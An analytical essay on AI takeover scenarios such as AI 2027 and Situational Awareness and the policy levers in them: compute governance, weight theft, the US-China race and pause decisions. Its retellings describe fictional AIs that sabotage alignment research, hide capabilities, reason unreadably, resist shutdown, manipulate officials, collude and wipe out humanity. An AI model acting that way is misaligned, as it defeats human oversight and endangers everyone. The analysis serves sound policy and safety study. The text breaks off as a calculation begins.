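# AI takeover scenarios built around policies such as compute controls and pauses

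## What are policy hooks, and which AI takeover stories rest on them?

An AI takeover scenario is a story about the near future in which AI systems end up in control, or come close. Forecasters and former AI company staff have published several long ones since 2024, and much of the plot in these depends on events that a government or a company could influence. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) centers on one such event, a committee decision in October 2027.

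In that story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, has a model named Agent-4 that does AI research better than any human. The previous model, Agent-3, tests it and finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some safety tasks, as one would expect if Agent-4 had been quietly sabotaging them. Tools that read Agent-4's internal activity keep flagging thoughts about deception and takeover. None of this is proof, but when the company's safety researchers learn of it, they circulate a memo explaining why it is concerning. A whistleblower leaks the memo to the New York Times, and the White House amends its contract with OpenBrain to set up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, a fictional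 Chinese company, is only two months behind. The story splits into two endings at this meeting, and humans stay in control in only one of them.

Decisions of this kind also matter in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, published in June 2024. They matter too in *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*.

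### The basic terms

AI takeover means AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. It need not begin with an escape or an attack. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues say an AI like Agent-4 would be more likely to stay in its datacentre, keep looking trustworthy and design its own successor than to escape, which people might notice.

A model is misaligned when its goals differ from those its developers intended. This can happen by accident, because developers cannot write goals into a model directly. They reward behaviour in training and hope that the right goals form. In *AI 2027*, the training process can check honesty only in narrow, verifiable domains, so Agent-4 learns whatever earns the highest scores, including merely seeming honest. A model can be misaligned without being hostile. Agent-3, for example, flatters its users and covers up failures but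 does not plot against the company.

Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The texts usually place it shortly after artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions of AGI vary, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, uses the term mainly for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level.

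The short step is the intelligence explosion, rapid progress that feeds on itself because AI does the research that improves AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure it with a multiplier, where 1.5 means that a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI help. In their story, the multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to about 50 by September 2027, which is close to a year of algorithmic progress every week. The process has limits. If human researchers would have run into diminishing returns after five to ten years, AIs working at a multiplier of 100 run into them after roughly 18 to 37 days. Better algorithms also supply only about half of ordinary AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which grows at its usual pace, so a tenfold multiplier speeds up overall progress only about fivefold.

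The field calls this computing power compute, meaning the chips and processing capacity used to train and run AI. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and the fictional Agent-1 takes 4 × 10²⁷, or 200 times as much. Compute governance means steering AI development by tracking, allocating or limiting compute.

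A training run uses compute to produce model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Aschenbrenner stresses in *Lock Down the Labs*, his chapter on security, that the weights are just a large file on a server. Anyone who copies the file has the model without paying to train it, and has no duty to keep its safeguards.

A pause or slowdown is a deliberate decision to stop developing more capable AI or to develop it more slowly. How much a leading developer gives up by doing this depends on its lead, the time a trailing developer would need to reach the leader's present capabilities. OpenBrain has a two-month lead when the committee meets, so a three-month halt would use up that lead if DeepCent kept working.

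### The four hooks

A policy hook is an event in a scenario where someone could change the outcome by using a specific policy. The committee's decision qualifies because a standing rule that a model under this kind of suspicion stays off until outside testers clear it would have taken the choice away from people who feared losing their lead. Agent-4's misalignment is a weaker candidate, although everything bad in the story depends on it, because a government can fund research on the problem but cannot mandate a solution.

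Governments can control training runs through the chips they use. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, as the blogger Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) points out, so the United States and China could require those firms to sell only to licensed customers, and could send inspectors to check. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes measures that don't need China's consent. It wants Congress and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, and wants intelligence agencies to develop their own ways to monitor compute. In *AI 2027*, which Alexander co-wrote, OpenBrain has stopped starting giant new runs by June 2027 and instead keeps training its existing model almost continuously. A law that applied only at the start of a large run would then cover little of its training,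 but a law about who may hold the chips would still apply.

**Weight theft.** The company acts first, by vetting staff, restricting access and cutting its servers' connections to the outside. After Chinese agents steal a model in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain closes many of its high-bandwidth links, and a similar theft would then take more than three months. Companies may not be able to stop a determined state alone. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report's finding that preventing such theft may be impossible without government assistance. Aschenbrenner goes further, citing an unnamed security expert's estimate that China could probably still steal the weights after an all-out private effort if it made them its top priority, and that only something like a government project would bring the odds below 10%. Because that is one person's estimate, the more cautious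 RAND finding is safer to rely on. Both point to a division of labour in which governments supply security clearances, counter-intelligence and physical protection for datacentres.

Only the American and Chinese governments can do much about the AI race between their countries, and they have two nearly opposite ways of doing it. A government can try to lengthen its lead, through export controls on chips or sabotage of the rival's project, so that it has time to be careful later. Aschenbrenner favours this approach because he thinks a lead of one to two years leaves a reasonable margin for safety, while a lead of one to two months leaves none. In Plan A, the two governments instead agree to regulate AI jointly and inspect each other's datacentres, which makes the lead matter less.

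A slowdown can come from a company shelving a model, a regulator forbidding its use, or two states agreeing on a ceiling for capabilities. Writing a scenario involves choosing which of these actors have a realistic chance of succeeding. *AI 2027* makes the executive branch practically the only body that can stop OpenBrain, and dismisses Congress and the courts in a footnote as too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed. That may well be a fair forecast, but a reader who takes the story as a guide will look to the White House for the remedy and hardly think about legislation.

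The hooks depend on one another. More compute lengthens a lead, a theft shortens it, and whether anyone dares to slow down depends on how long the lead is. In *IV. The Project*, the chapter on a government AI programme, Aschenbrenner combines all four hooks in one imagined dilemma. Safety measurements look ambiguous and officials wonder whether to delay the next training run by three months, but the latest intelligence is that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead.

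### What the three texts are for

*Situational Awareness* is an argumentative essay with no characters or continuous plot. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) put it at 50,000 words over 165 pages. It can fairly be read as a forecast with recommendations attached. Aschenbrenner considers AGI by 2027 plausible and predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He calls the prediction about the project "not normative, but descriptive", but in the same chapter he also calls the project the only sane option and says that an early start would be better than a late one. His chapter on security lists measures that he wants companies and the government to begin at once. Axios also noted that he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI, which is a reason to read his timelines with some care but does not obviously explain a preference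 for government control.

*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, appeared on 3 April 2025. It is a narrative dated mostly month by month, and the authors defend its numbers in boxes and supplements. They say it is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that they aim for predictive accuracy. In a footnote, they add that some people mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of a self-fulfilling prophecy, and that they themselves emphatically do not.

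Their account of how they worked partly supports this. They wrote one period after another until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and did it again. They first wrote the ending in which the race continues, based on what seemed most plausible to them. They wrote the slowdown ending afterwards, because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises, and found it harder. In a box in the text, they warn that they do not endorse many of the choices in either branch, but acknowledge that they think slowing down is better than racing. They deny that they wrote the story to serve that preference.

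The AI Futures Project calls Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction", though it considers the scenario plausible enough to aim for. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on it on 9 July 2026. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists six authors. Larsen, Dean, Lifland and Kokotajlo also wrote *AI 2027*, while Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt are new. Like *AI 2027*, Plan A is a dated narrative with supplements, but one in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Alexander, who contributed some of the writing but is not a named author, says that in the plot America makes only good choices and everyone else has to behave believably.

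### Containing a hook and promoting a policy

Two texts can use the same policy hook for different purposes. *2028 AI leadership*, from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, clearly uses its story to argue for a policy. It presents two versions of 2028. In one, policymakers tighten controls on the compute that reaches Chinese laboratories, and democracies hold a commanding lead. In the other, policymakers loosen those controls or fail to build on the present lead, and China is competitive near the frontier.

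*AI 2027* also contains chip controls and a race with China, but their presence alone doesn't show why they were included. The authors may have thought them likely. Stories also need moments when somebody makes a decision, and a vote makes a better scene than gradual change. A third possible reason, and a respectable one, is that these details are useful to planners. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding, much as defence planners do, and to tie forecasts to the choices decision-makers face. An author who followed that advice would include many policy hooks without favouring any particular law.

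A match between the authors' policy views and their plot also doesn't settle much about which shaped the other, because either order would produce the same scenes. People who expect a dangerous race will usually want to slow it down, and people who already want to slow it down may find a dangerous race easy to imagine.

The authors' denial counts for something, since they know what they intended, but they are less able to judge what shaped their sense of what is plausible. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and in technical work. People who work on treaties and export controls tend to bring them up, which could influence the authors without anyone intending to persuade.

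Better evidence would include discarded drafts and records of what the authors cut, for whom, and whether they settled on the danger or the remedy first. Some of this is public for Plan A. Alexander reports that the team moved its material on dividing up the galaxies out of the main text because they worried that Washington policymakers would find it too strange. Concern for an audience therefore shaped how the text treats the distant future, after the danger has passed, but not its choice of danger.

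## How does Situational Awareness turn a forecast into a case for a government project?

Aschenbrenner builds his case as a series of forecasts. He predicts that compute and algorithms will keep improving, AI will learn to do AI research, and superintelligence will follow, giving whoever has it a decisive military advantage. He expects the US government to step in because American companies cannot keep the technology from Chinese spies. Most of the forecasts come with a danger and a measure against it, and he presents the last one, the government project, as a remedy as well as a forecast.

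### From trend lines to superintelligence

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) starts from the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, OpenAI models that he compares to a preschooler and a smart high-school student. He credits three trends for the change. Training compute grew by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, each year. Better algorithms got about three times as much out of the same compute each year. Developers also removed obvious handicaps, for instance by giving models tools, a process he calls "unhobbling". At these rates, "effective compute", which is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, would grow 10,000-fold in four years. He expects more, about 100,000-fold by the end of 2027, and with it another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He therefore finds it "strikingly plausible" that models will do the work of an AI researcher by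 2027.

The clusters of linked chips that train these models have to grow too. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Aschenbrenner projects one around 2030 that draws 100 gigawatts, more than a fifth of American electricity production. He worries that American permits and climate commitments will delay construction and that companies will build in Middle Eastern autocracies instead. He likens this to building and storing nuclear weapons abroad. He proposes deregulation and natural gas, and estimates that about 1,200 new wells could fuel the cluster.

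For the next stage, the intelligence explosion, Aschenbrenner estimates in *From AGI to Superintelligence* how many automated researchers could run on the chips of 2027. He assumes tens of millions of chips at a dollar an hour each, and about 33,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) per dollar. That makes roughly a trillion tokens an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, that equals the thinking of almost 200 million people, or about 100 million if half the chips are used for experiments.

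Aschenbrenner claims that a million times more researchers would speed up algorithmic progress only tenfold, because they would all need the same limited compute to test their ideas. That would still fit a decade of progress into a year. His friend James Bradbury objects that tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning and contribute little at the frontier, apparently because they lack compute. Aschenbrenner answers that most of them work on the wrong problems and don't have access to what the companies know. That may explain why academics contribute little, but it doesn't show how far clever planning can replace experiments, and he grants that uncertainty on this point is reasonable.

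Situational Awareness also answers the objection that ideas get harder to find, using what it calls napkin math. Algorithms improved about 100-fold in four years, while the research effort at a leading company grew perhaps tenfold. If a 100-fold improvement also makes automated research 100 times more plentiful, each round of progress adds more research effort than the next round needs. The tenfold figure is a guess, and the conclusion is sensitive to it. Allowing for delays, Situational Awareness forecasts that AI will speed up research by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027, and by ten times or more in 2028 or 2029.

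The danger at this stage is loss of control. Developers steer current models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training strengthens the behaviour they approve of. Aschenbrenner's chapter *Superalignment* explains that this method fails once people can't judge the answers. If raters can't tell whether a million lines of code contain a hidden backdoor, they can't penalise the model for adding one. Aschenbrenner supports research on several partial methods, such as using AI assistants to help people check other AIs, and then wants to have the first automated researchers that people can trust work on the harder part of the problem.

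### How the forecasts have fared

The compute figures are the easiest to check. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks the largest datacentres and measures their computing power in equivalents of Nvidia's widely used H100 chip. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extrapolates past growth to 2030.

| Largest cluster | Aschenbrenner's forecast, June 2024 | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| About 2026 | 1 million H100s, 1 gigawatt | 760,000 in May 2026, with 1.1 million due in July (Epoch AI) |
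| About 2028 | 10 million H100s, 10 gigawatts | 3.7 million due in January 2028 (Epoch AI) |
| About 2030 | 100 million H100s, 100 gigawatts, over $1 trillion | 9 gigawatts, $200 billion (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*) |

His forecast was close for both 2026 and the pace of growth. Epoch's *Largest AI Data Center* finds that the record has doubled every seven months, almost exactly the rate needed for tenfold growth every two years. Plans for January 2028 fall well short of his 10 million, though his figure is for all of 2028 and companies may still announce larger sites.

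Power has grown more slowly than he expected. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a doubling time of ten months. At that rate, power would grow from a one-gigawatt site in 2026 to about 28 gigawatts in 2030. Compute per watt has evidently improved, so the slower growth weakens his case for an emergency expansion of the electricity supply more than it weakens his forecast of AI progress.

The central forecast, that AI will be able to do a researcher's job by the end of 2027, has a deadline a year away. Two months after the essay appeared, Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that it rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. The assumption about compute has since held up well. The other two trends are harder for outsiders to measure, because companies publish less about their methods than about their data centers.

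Aschenbrenner also predicted that American laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months. That window closed in June 2026, but a successful theft may never become public, so the prediction is nearly impossible to check. The weak security he criticized did persist after the essay. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, describes AI companies as far from secure enough to withstand an attack by a state.

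### Why theft becomes a safety problem

*Lock Down the Labs* covers algorithmic secrets, the methods for training a leading model, as well as the weights. Aschenbrenner thinks these secrets need protection sooner, because companies work out how to build AGI years before there is an AGI to steal. He estimates that they are worth at least a tenfold increase in compute. He guesses that export controls raise China's compute costs about threefold, so a leak could more than cancel their effect. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, recounts that OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner himself in April 2024 for what the company regarded as leaking. He describes it as asking outside experts for feedback on a safety document.

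In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argues that China could catch up once its leaders take AGI seriously. China makes chips that he considers good enough, and in a decade it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. It would get the algorithms by stealing them. Chinese data centers have been much smaller so far. Alibaba's data center at Zhangbei had computing power equivalent to about 66,000 H100 chips in September 2025.

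*Situational Awareness* describes the stakes as primarily military. It compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the technological gap in the Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. It says such a lead might even let the leading country destroy a rival's nuclear forces.

The same lead is meant to give the United States time to work on alignment. If it is two years ahead when its safety tests give ambiguous results, it can stop for six months, or move much of its compute from building stronger models to studying the ones it has, and still be ahead afterwards. But if China has just stolen the weights of the first automated researcher, China can start its own intelligence explosion at once, however far behind it was, and may skip the precautions. The United States could then lose the race by pausing for six months, and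 Aschenbrenner expects it to press on. The theft would therefore make a badly aligned superintelligence more likely in both countries, even though it doesn't change the model's goals.

The strength of this argument depends on how hard alignment is. Aschenbrenner considers it solvable and writes that misaligned superintelligence is "probably not the biggest AI risk". He worries more about new means of mass killing. A two-year lead is an excellent safety measure if months of extra work could solve alignment, but it helps very little if the problem will take decades, and hurrying to gain the lead may then do net harm.

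### Why not a pause or a treaty?

An agreement with China could in principle provide the same time, but Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that any government that took the risks seriously would also see that a few months' lead could decide who dominates the world. Each side would be tempted to break out with a secret crash programme and would fear that the other was doing so. He contrasts this with the nuclear arms control of the 1980s, when the superpowers each kept thousands of warheads and neither would have gained much by building some more. An agreement to have no superintelligence would be like an agreement to have no nuclear weapons, because the first side to cheat would gain a decisive advantage.

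Situational Awareness proposes a deal, but only once it is clear that the United States will win the AI race. The United States would then offer China and others a share of the peaceful benefits of AI and a promise not to interfere in their affairs, in return for safety rules and an end to rival projects.

In *Parting Thoughts*, Aschenbrenner dismisses an indefinite pause as "clearly not the way" and says that because America must lead, it can't simply pause. He does not discuss alternatives such as a pause with an end date or one that inspectors could verify. His own plan includes a delay of perhaps six months, so he objects to slowing down without a lead that allows for it.

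The breakout argument is the serious one here, but it fits awkwardly with his forecasts of enormous clusters and power stations, which are hard to hide. Critics have noted that if only a few states can afford the attempt, good surveillance might be enough to enforce a ban. That answer is weakest against theft, because a state that stole a finished automated researcher could run it on datacentres it already owned for other purposes.

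### Dangers of the remedy

In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner expects a government project that could stop short of outright nationalisation. The companies might merge more or less voluntarily and work with the Pentagon much as Boeing does, while Congress appropriates trillions and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. He thinks regulation would be too slow for a year in which the situation changes every week. He also says that security alone in some sense makes the project necessary. *AI Frontiers' Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* suggests that even a government project would find security hard, because it would have to invent defences against kinds of attack that are specific to AI.

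Aschenbrenner takes the danger of concentrated power seriously when the power is private. He thinks a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the US government without the cooperation of the company's staff, because AI would have replaced most of them. He trusts the state more because courts, laws and norms, such as generals refusing illegal orders, have restrained it for centuries. He suggests Senate confirmation for the project's key officials and hopes that allied democracies will act as a further check.

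Aschenbrenner's own account of dictatorship suggests that this answer is incomplete. He warns that a ruler with a perfectly obedient robotic army would no longer have to fear a coup. In the United States, the same army would remove the safeguard of a general who refuses an order. He acknowledges that hardly anyone has worked out how the checks would operate, but treats this as a task for the project's designers rather than a reason to hesitate about building it.

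The project could also provoke the war it is meant to prevent. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner says that countries will have a big incentive to disable enemy clusters before someone pulls irreversibly ahead, and he sees a real chance of the AGI race ending amid a world war. He proposes guarding the datacentres and offering China the deal before it attempts something desperate. But China would have the most reason to attack while the outcome was still open, and he would make the offer only once it was settled.

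Better security might even encourage racing. *Peter Jordan's Quick takes* points out that if anyone could steal any model, nobody would gain much by paying to train one, and that securing the weights restores the incentive to invest. That is true at the extreme, but companies were already spending billions in 2024 with security that Aschenbrenner considered dreadful, so poor security had done little to deter them.

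The government project may also fail at its main purpose. *AI Frontiers' Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* considers it unlikely that either country will hold a decisive lead for long. In that case, the United States would have raced without getting the two years of safety meant to justify racing. Aschenbrenner is not confident that the government would be competent, and argues only that leaving superintelligence to start-ups is worse.

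### Does the essay help to cause the race?

Deogin (2024), in *Against Aschenbrenner*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that *Situational Awareness* makes the race it describes more likely by making AI a matter of national security. The argument relies on securitisation theory, which studies how issues come to count as security threats in international relations. An issue becomes securitised when someone with authority declares it a threat to survival and the audience accepts that, along with emergency measures it would normally refuse. To show that the number of deaths does not decide which issues are treated this way, Deogin imagines a coal plant near a border that kills ten of the neighbouring country's citizens a year. Nobody would expect the neighbour to bomb the plant, but if a missile killed five people, bombing the launch site would be a real possibility.

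Nathan Sears applied this theory to threats to all of humanity in his 2023 doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto. He examined ten cases, including atomic energy, biological weapons, the ozone hole, climate change and AI. As Deogin summarises the thesis, descriptions of the threat that focused on protecting humanity and favoured mutual restraint competed with ones that focused on protecting the nation and favoured strength. When the national version prevailed among the great powers, they failed to deal with the common danger, as happened with attempts to put atomic energy under international control in the 1940s. Action on the ozone hole and biological weapons was at least partly successful.

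Deogin reads Aschenbrenner's case as one about national security rather than humanity, counting 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity". The count is weak evidence, since Aschenbrenner also argues that American leadership is the only realistic path to safe AGI for anyone. Deogin's stronger argument is that the project's supporters must persuade Washington that falling behind threatens the nation's survival to get funding, then persuade the same people to let China catch up a little so that the lead can be used for safety. There are discouraging precedents. The Manhattan Project continued after the Nazi bomb effort had failed, and American officials believed in a nonexistent "missile gap" during the Cold War.

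Deogin adds that if AGI is so expensive that only a mobilised state will pay for it, persuading the state to mobilise brings AGI closer. On that view, Aschenbrenner's short timeline depends partly on people taking his advice.

Sears's cases, at least as Deogin presents them, don't establish the direction of cause. Great powers may fail to cooperate because their leaders talk about national survival, or leaders may talk that way because a technology offers a military advantage. The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer offered no such advantage, which may be why that case went comparatively well. Biological weapons are stronger evidence for Deogin, since states agreed to restrain them despite their military uses.

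Stephen Clare made the most important reply in a comment under the post. He wrote that Deogin treats the matter as a choice between narratives and leaves out incentives. If the advantage from superintelligence is real, Clare argued, governments will see it however an essayist describes it, and a responsible government has to plan for that. He pointed to the passage where Aschenbrenner argues that a treaty would be unstable. Deogin admitted missing it but said it was too brief to justify dismissing cooperation. Clare agreed that Aschenbrenner is far too dismissive, but said a critic must also show that racing is more dangerous than trying for an agreement that might collapse.

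The rivalry certainly came before the essay. The United States was already restricting chip exports, and Deogin, following Sears, accepts that states had earlier treated AI as a route to national supremacy. But Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the Chinese leadership probably had not yet grasped what AGI would mean, and he expected it to take notice as AI revenue soared and trillion-dollar clusters went up. American conduct could therefore help turn the rivalry into the all-out race he feared.

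Planning for a rival therefore justifies guarding the weights more clearly than it justifies the whole government project. Deogin is content with tighter security and thinks ordinary politics can deliver it without a national emergency. Aschenbrenner doubts that ordinary politics can, because he thinks stopping an all-out Chinese effort would take constant monitoring of researchers and the threat of prison for leakers.

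## What work do compute, theft, the race and the slowdown vote do in AI 2027?

*AI 2027* includes many of the events that Aschenbrenner forecast, and it gives nearly every step a date and a number. Readers can therefore change a number or remove an event and ask whether the ending still follows.

### From the first large runs to the vote

In late 2025, OpenBrain is building a network of datacentres with the computing power of 2.5 million H100 chips, and has spent $100 billion on it. The company mainly wants models that speed up AI research. In mid-2026, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute. Its chips are smuggled, older imports, or domestic ones about three years behind the best. DeepCent trails OpenBrain by about six months. The Chinese leadership responds by pooling the country's AI research and sending more than 80% of new chips to one heavily guarded site at the Tianwan nuclear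 power plant.

Chinese intelligence thinks it can probably steal OpenBrain's weights only once, because the company will notice and tighten its security. China's leaders therefore pass up Agent-1 and wait for Agent-2, which triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. OpenBrain's defences meet the third of RAND's five security levels, which is enough against criminal gangs and disloyal employees but not against a state. In February 2027, the company shows Agent-2 to American officials. The President decides against nationalising OpenBrain and adds security requirements to its defence contract, but Chinese agents take the weights before the new measures can help. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little damage because China has cut the Tianwan site off from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan.

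By August, DeepCent is two months behind. It has 10% of the world's AI compute, against 20% for OpenBrain and 70% for all American companies together. AI makes DeepCent's research 10 times faster and OpenBrain's 25 times faster. American investigators have caught the last Chinese spy at OpenBrain, so DeepCent must now train its own models, and the gap is more likely to grow than to shrink. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains that China has about 15% of the world's compute and puts two-thirds of it into one national project, while American compute is divided among several companies, the largest with 15–20% of the world total, so the United States has a modest advantage.

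Agent-4's misalignment has a separate history that begins in March 2027, when OpenBrain adopts a design called neuralese. Earlier models did their longer reasoning in English text that researchers could read. The new ones pass long lists of numbers back to themselves, which may carry more than 1,000 times as much information but which people can't read. Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 and trains mostly on completing difficult tasks. It ends up wanting to keep doing AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. It does most of its work as instructed, but it sabotages the small part of alignment research that might expose it and plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to itself.

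The safety team first takes its evidence to the company's leaders, who are interested but won't stop on their own with DeepCent so close. After the leak to the New York Times, Congress issues subpoenas, and European leaders demand a pause, joined by Russia and China. The White House sets up the Oversight Committee in response to several worries, including lost jobs and the power of a single private company. At the committee's meeting, OpenBrain's chief executive suggests, as a compromise, giving Agent-4 more safety training and monitoring it more closely while work continues at almost full speed.

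### Two votes of six to four

The committee splits 6–4 in both endings, so the fate of humanity turns on two members changing sides.

In the race ending, six committee members vote to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain applies quick fixes that remove the warning signs without changing the model's goals. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4. By November 2027, Agent-5 works inside the company and controls much of the evidence the committee sees. DeepCent is now three months behind. China's leader, whose own safety researchers have frightened him, offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop while he is winning, and he agrees.

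In *AI 2027*, the following month is probably the last in which people could have kept control. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials, persuades the military to rely on it, and privately reaches an understanding with its Chinese counterpart. In 2029, the two governments end their arms build-up and replace both AIs with a jointly designed successor, which they wrongly believe will serve both nations. The successor serves the two AIs, and in mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories.

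In the slowdown ending, six members vote to slow down. OpenBrain first locks the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate, so half a million of them have to write to one another in English. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which gives it five times the expertise it had before. They question isolated earlier versions of Agent-4 about its research, and the versions contradict one another. The researchers work out from the lies that Agent-4 has largely learned how to interpret the inner workings of neural networks and has been hiding this so that it can shape its successor. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

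The replacement, Safer-1, makes research 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. It is misaligned too, because it was trained in much the same way, but it reasons in English, so researchers can read its thoughts and would notice a plot. They try one training method after another, checking each time what the model thinks, and by January 2028 they have an aligned model, Safer-2.

The pause uses up OpenBrain's lead, and by December OpenBrain and DeepCent have models of similar ability. OpenBrain regains its advantage through extra compute. In November, the President uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to close the AGI projects of the five leading American competitors and sell most of their chips to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of world compute rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. By February, its research is running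 at 200 times normal speed and DeepCent's at 150, and American cyberattacks are slowing the Chinese project by 40%.

In the slowdown ending, superintelligence arrives in April 2028, only four months later than in the race ending. Some of the alignment researchers beg for more time before the last step and don't get it. The President also rejects an early compromise with China to pursue outright victory. Peace comes in July, when China's misaligned AI secretly betrays its own government to the American one. Humans keep control, but power rests with a committee of executives and officials, and *AI 2027* leaves open whether they give it up.

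### Taking out one hook at a time

In AI 2027, China's theft of Agent-2 means that OpenBrain risks losing its lead if it stops, but it doesn't make the AI any more dangerous. Without the theft, Agent-4 would still train the same way and acquire the same goals, since its training doesn't depend on who has a copy of an earlier model. DeepCent was six months behind before the theft and short of chips, so it would probably still be about that far behind in October 2027, and OpenBrain could stop for three months and stay ahead. OpenBrain's closest competitors would be American companies, whose models in July 2027 are roughly where OpenBrain was in January. The White House could deal with those companies by law, as it does in the slowdown ending.

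Max Harms thinks the plot doesn't need the theft. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, part of a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series in which writers speak for themselves, he doubts that China would use up so many intelligence assets on stealing weights by February 2027. He thinks this hardly matters, because American spies would notice if China nationalised its AI companies, and Washington would react in much the same way. Nationalisation alone would explain Washington's reaction but not why DeepCent is so close. However, Harms also expects centralisation to give China better algorithms, and would not be surprised if it had drawn level or taken the lead by August 2027.

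Without a Chinese project, the committee members who want to continue could still argue that the evidence against Agent-4 is inconclusive, but not that America might lose its lead by waiting for better evidence. *AI 2027*'s takeaways list the international race as a reason for cutting corners on safety, and the committee scene supports this.

Yet some of the haste would remain. OpenBrain is also competing with American companies, and in April 2027 it generally expects anyone who doubts its alignment methods to prove the doubts right. Stronger evidence comes from the race ending, where China proposes that both sides stop and the President refuses because he is ahead, even though a mutual stop would remove most of the disadvantage of stopping. Agent-5 is already shaping what officials believe by then, so the decision is not wholly human. Still, fear of falling behind can't explain the refusal,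 and the prospect of winning is enough to keep the President going.

The effect of stopping compute growth depends on when it stops. A freeze on new chips in 2027 would come late, because AI could keep finding better uses for existing chips. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander writes that the team asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI assistants but no extra compute. Most said somewhat faster. The team expects such gains to compound, and estimates that the whole progression to superintelligence would take about a year. Removing chips that OpenBrain already has would slow progress more, because a shortage of chips constantly delays its experiments.

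A law on large training runs might also have caught Agent-4. Although OpenBrain no longer starts giant runs by June 2027, a note by Kokotajlo and Lifland describes a very large one a few months later. They assume a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A 30-year-old has lived about 10⁹ seconds, so learning everything that person knows took about 10²⁴ operations. The new AI design is 4,000 times less efficient and needs 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP to match one person, or 4 × 10²⁸ to absorb ten lifetimes of knowledge. Training it occupies much of OpenBrain's cluster for about three weeks. The larger figure is ten times what Agent-1 took. A regulator who licensed runs of that size could have asked questions before the model existed.

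Compute also makes up for the time OpenBrain loses in the slowdown. If the President couldn't transfer the other companies' chips to OpenBrain, it would come out of its pause level with DeepCent and with only twice DeepCent's compute. China would then have a better chance of reaching superintelligence first, with a misaligned model that its makers have persuaded themselves to trust.

The two endings diverge only at the vote. Without a vote, OpenBrain carries on and the race ending follows. The vote depends on somebody catching Agent-4, since otherwise there would be no memo to leak and no committee to receive it. In another note, AI 2027 calls it "very plausible" that nobody would catch it, because the model is already somewhat superhuman and it is unclear how hard a real company would look.

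None of the four removals prevents the misalignment. Reversing the decision to use neuralese comes closer. AI 2027 acknowledges that if the first AIs to automate research still reason mostly in honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story should be considerably more hopeful. Readable reasoning lets people discover bad goals in time, though it doesn't guarantee good ones, as Safer-1 shows. A government could require it by policy. It affects whether anyone can detect the danger, while theft and the race mostly affect how much time people have to respond.

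On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander treats the neuralese decision as pivotal and hopes that researchers who face it will remember it as the one that doomed humanity in *AI 2027*. He is one of the scenario's five authors but speaks only for himself, and he presents this among the things he came to believe while working on it. He evidently hoped the story would influence a real decision, though one about model design, which has little to do with chips or treaties.

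### How the lead sets the price of stopping

A simple calculation, which does not come from *AI 2027*, illustrates how much depends on DeepCent being two months behind. It assumes that the leader stops completely, that the rival keeps going at a steady pace, and that the safety work takes three months, roughly the time between the October vote and the aligned Safer-2 in January.

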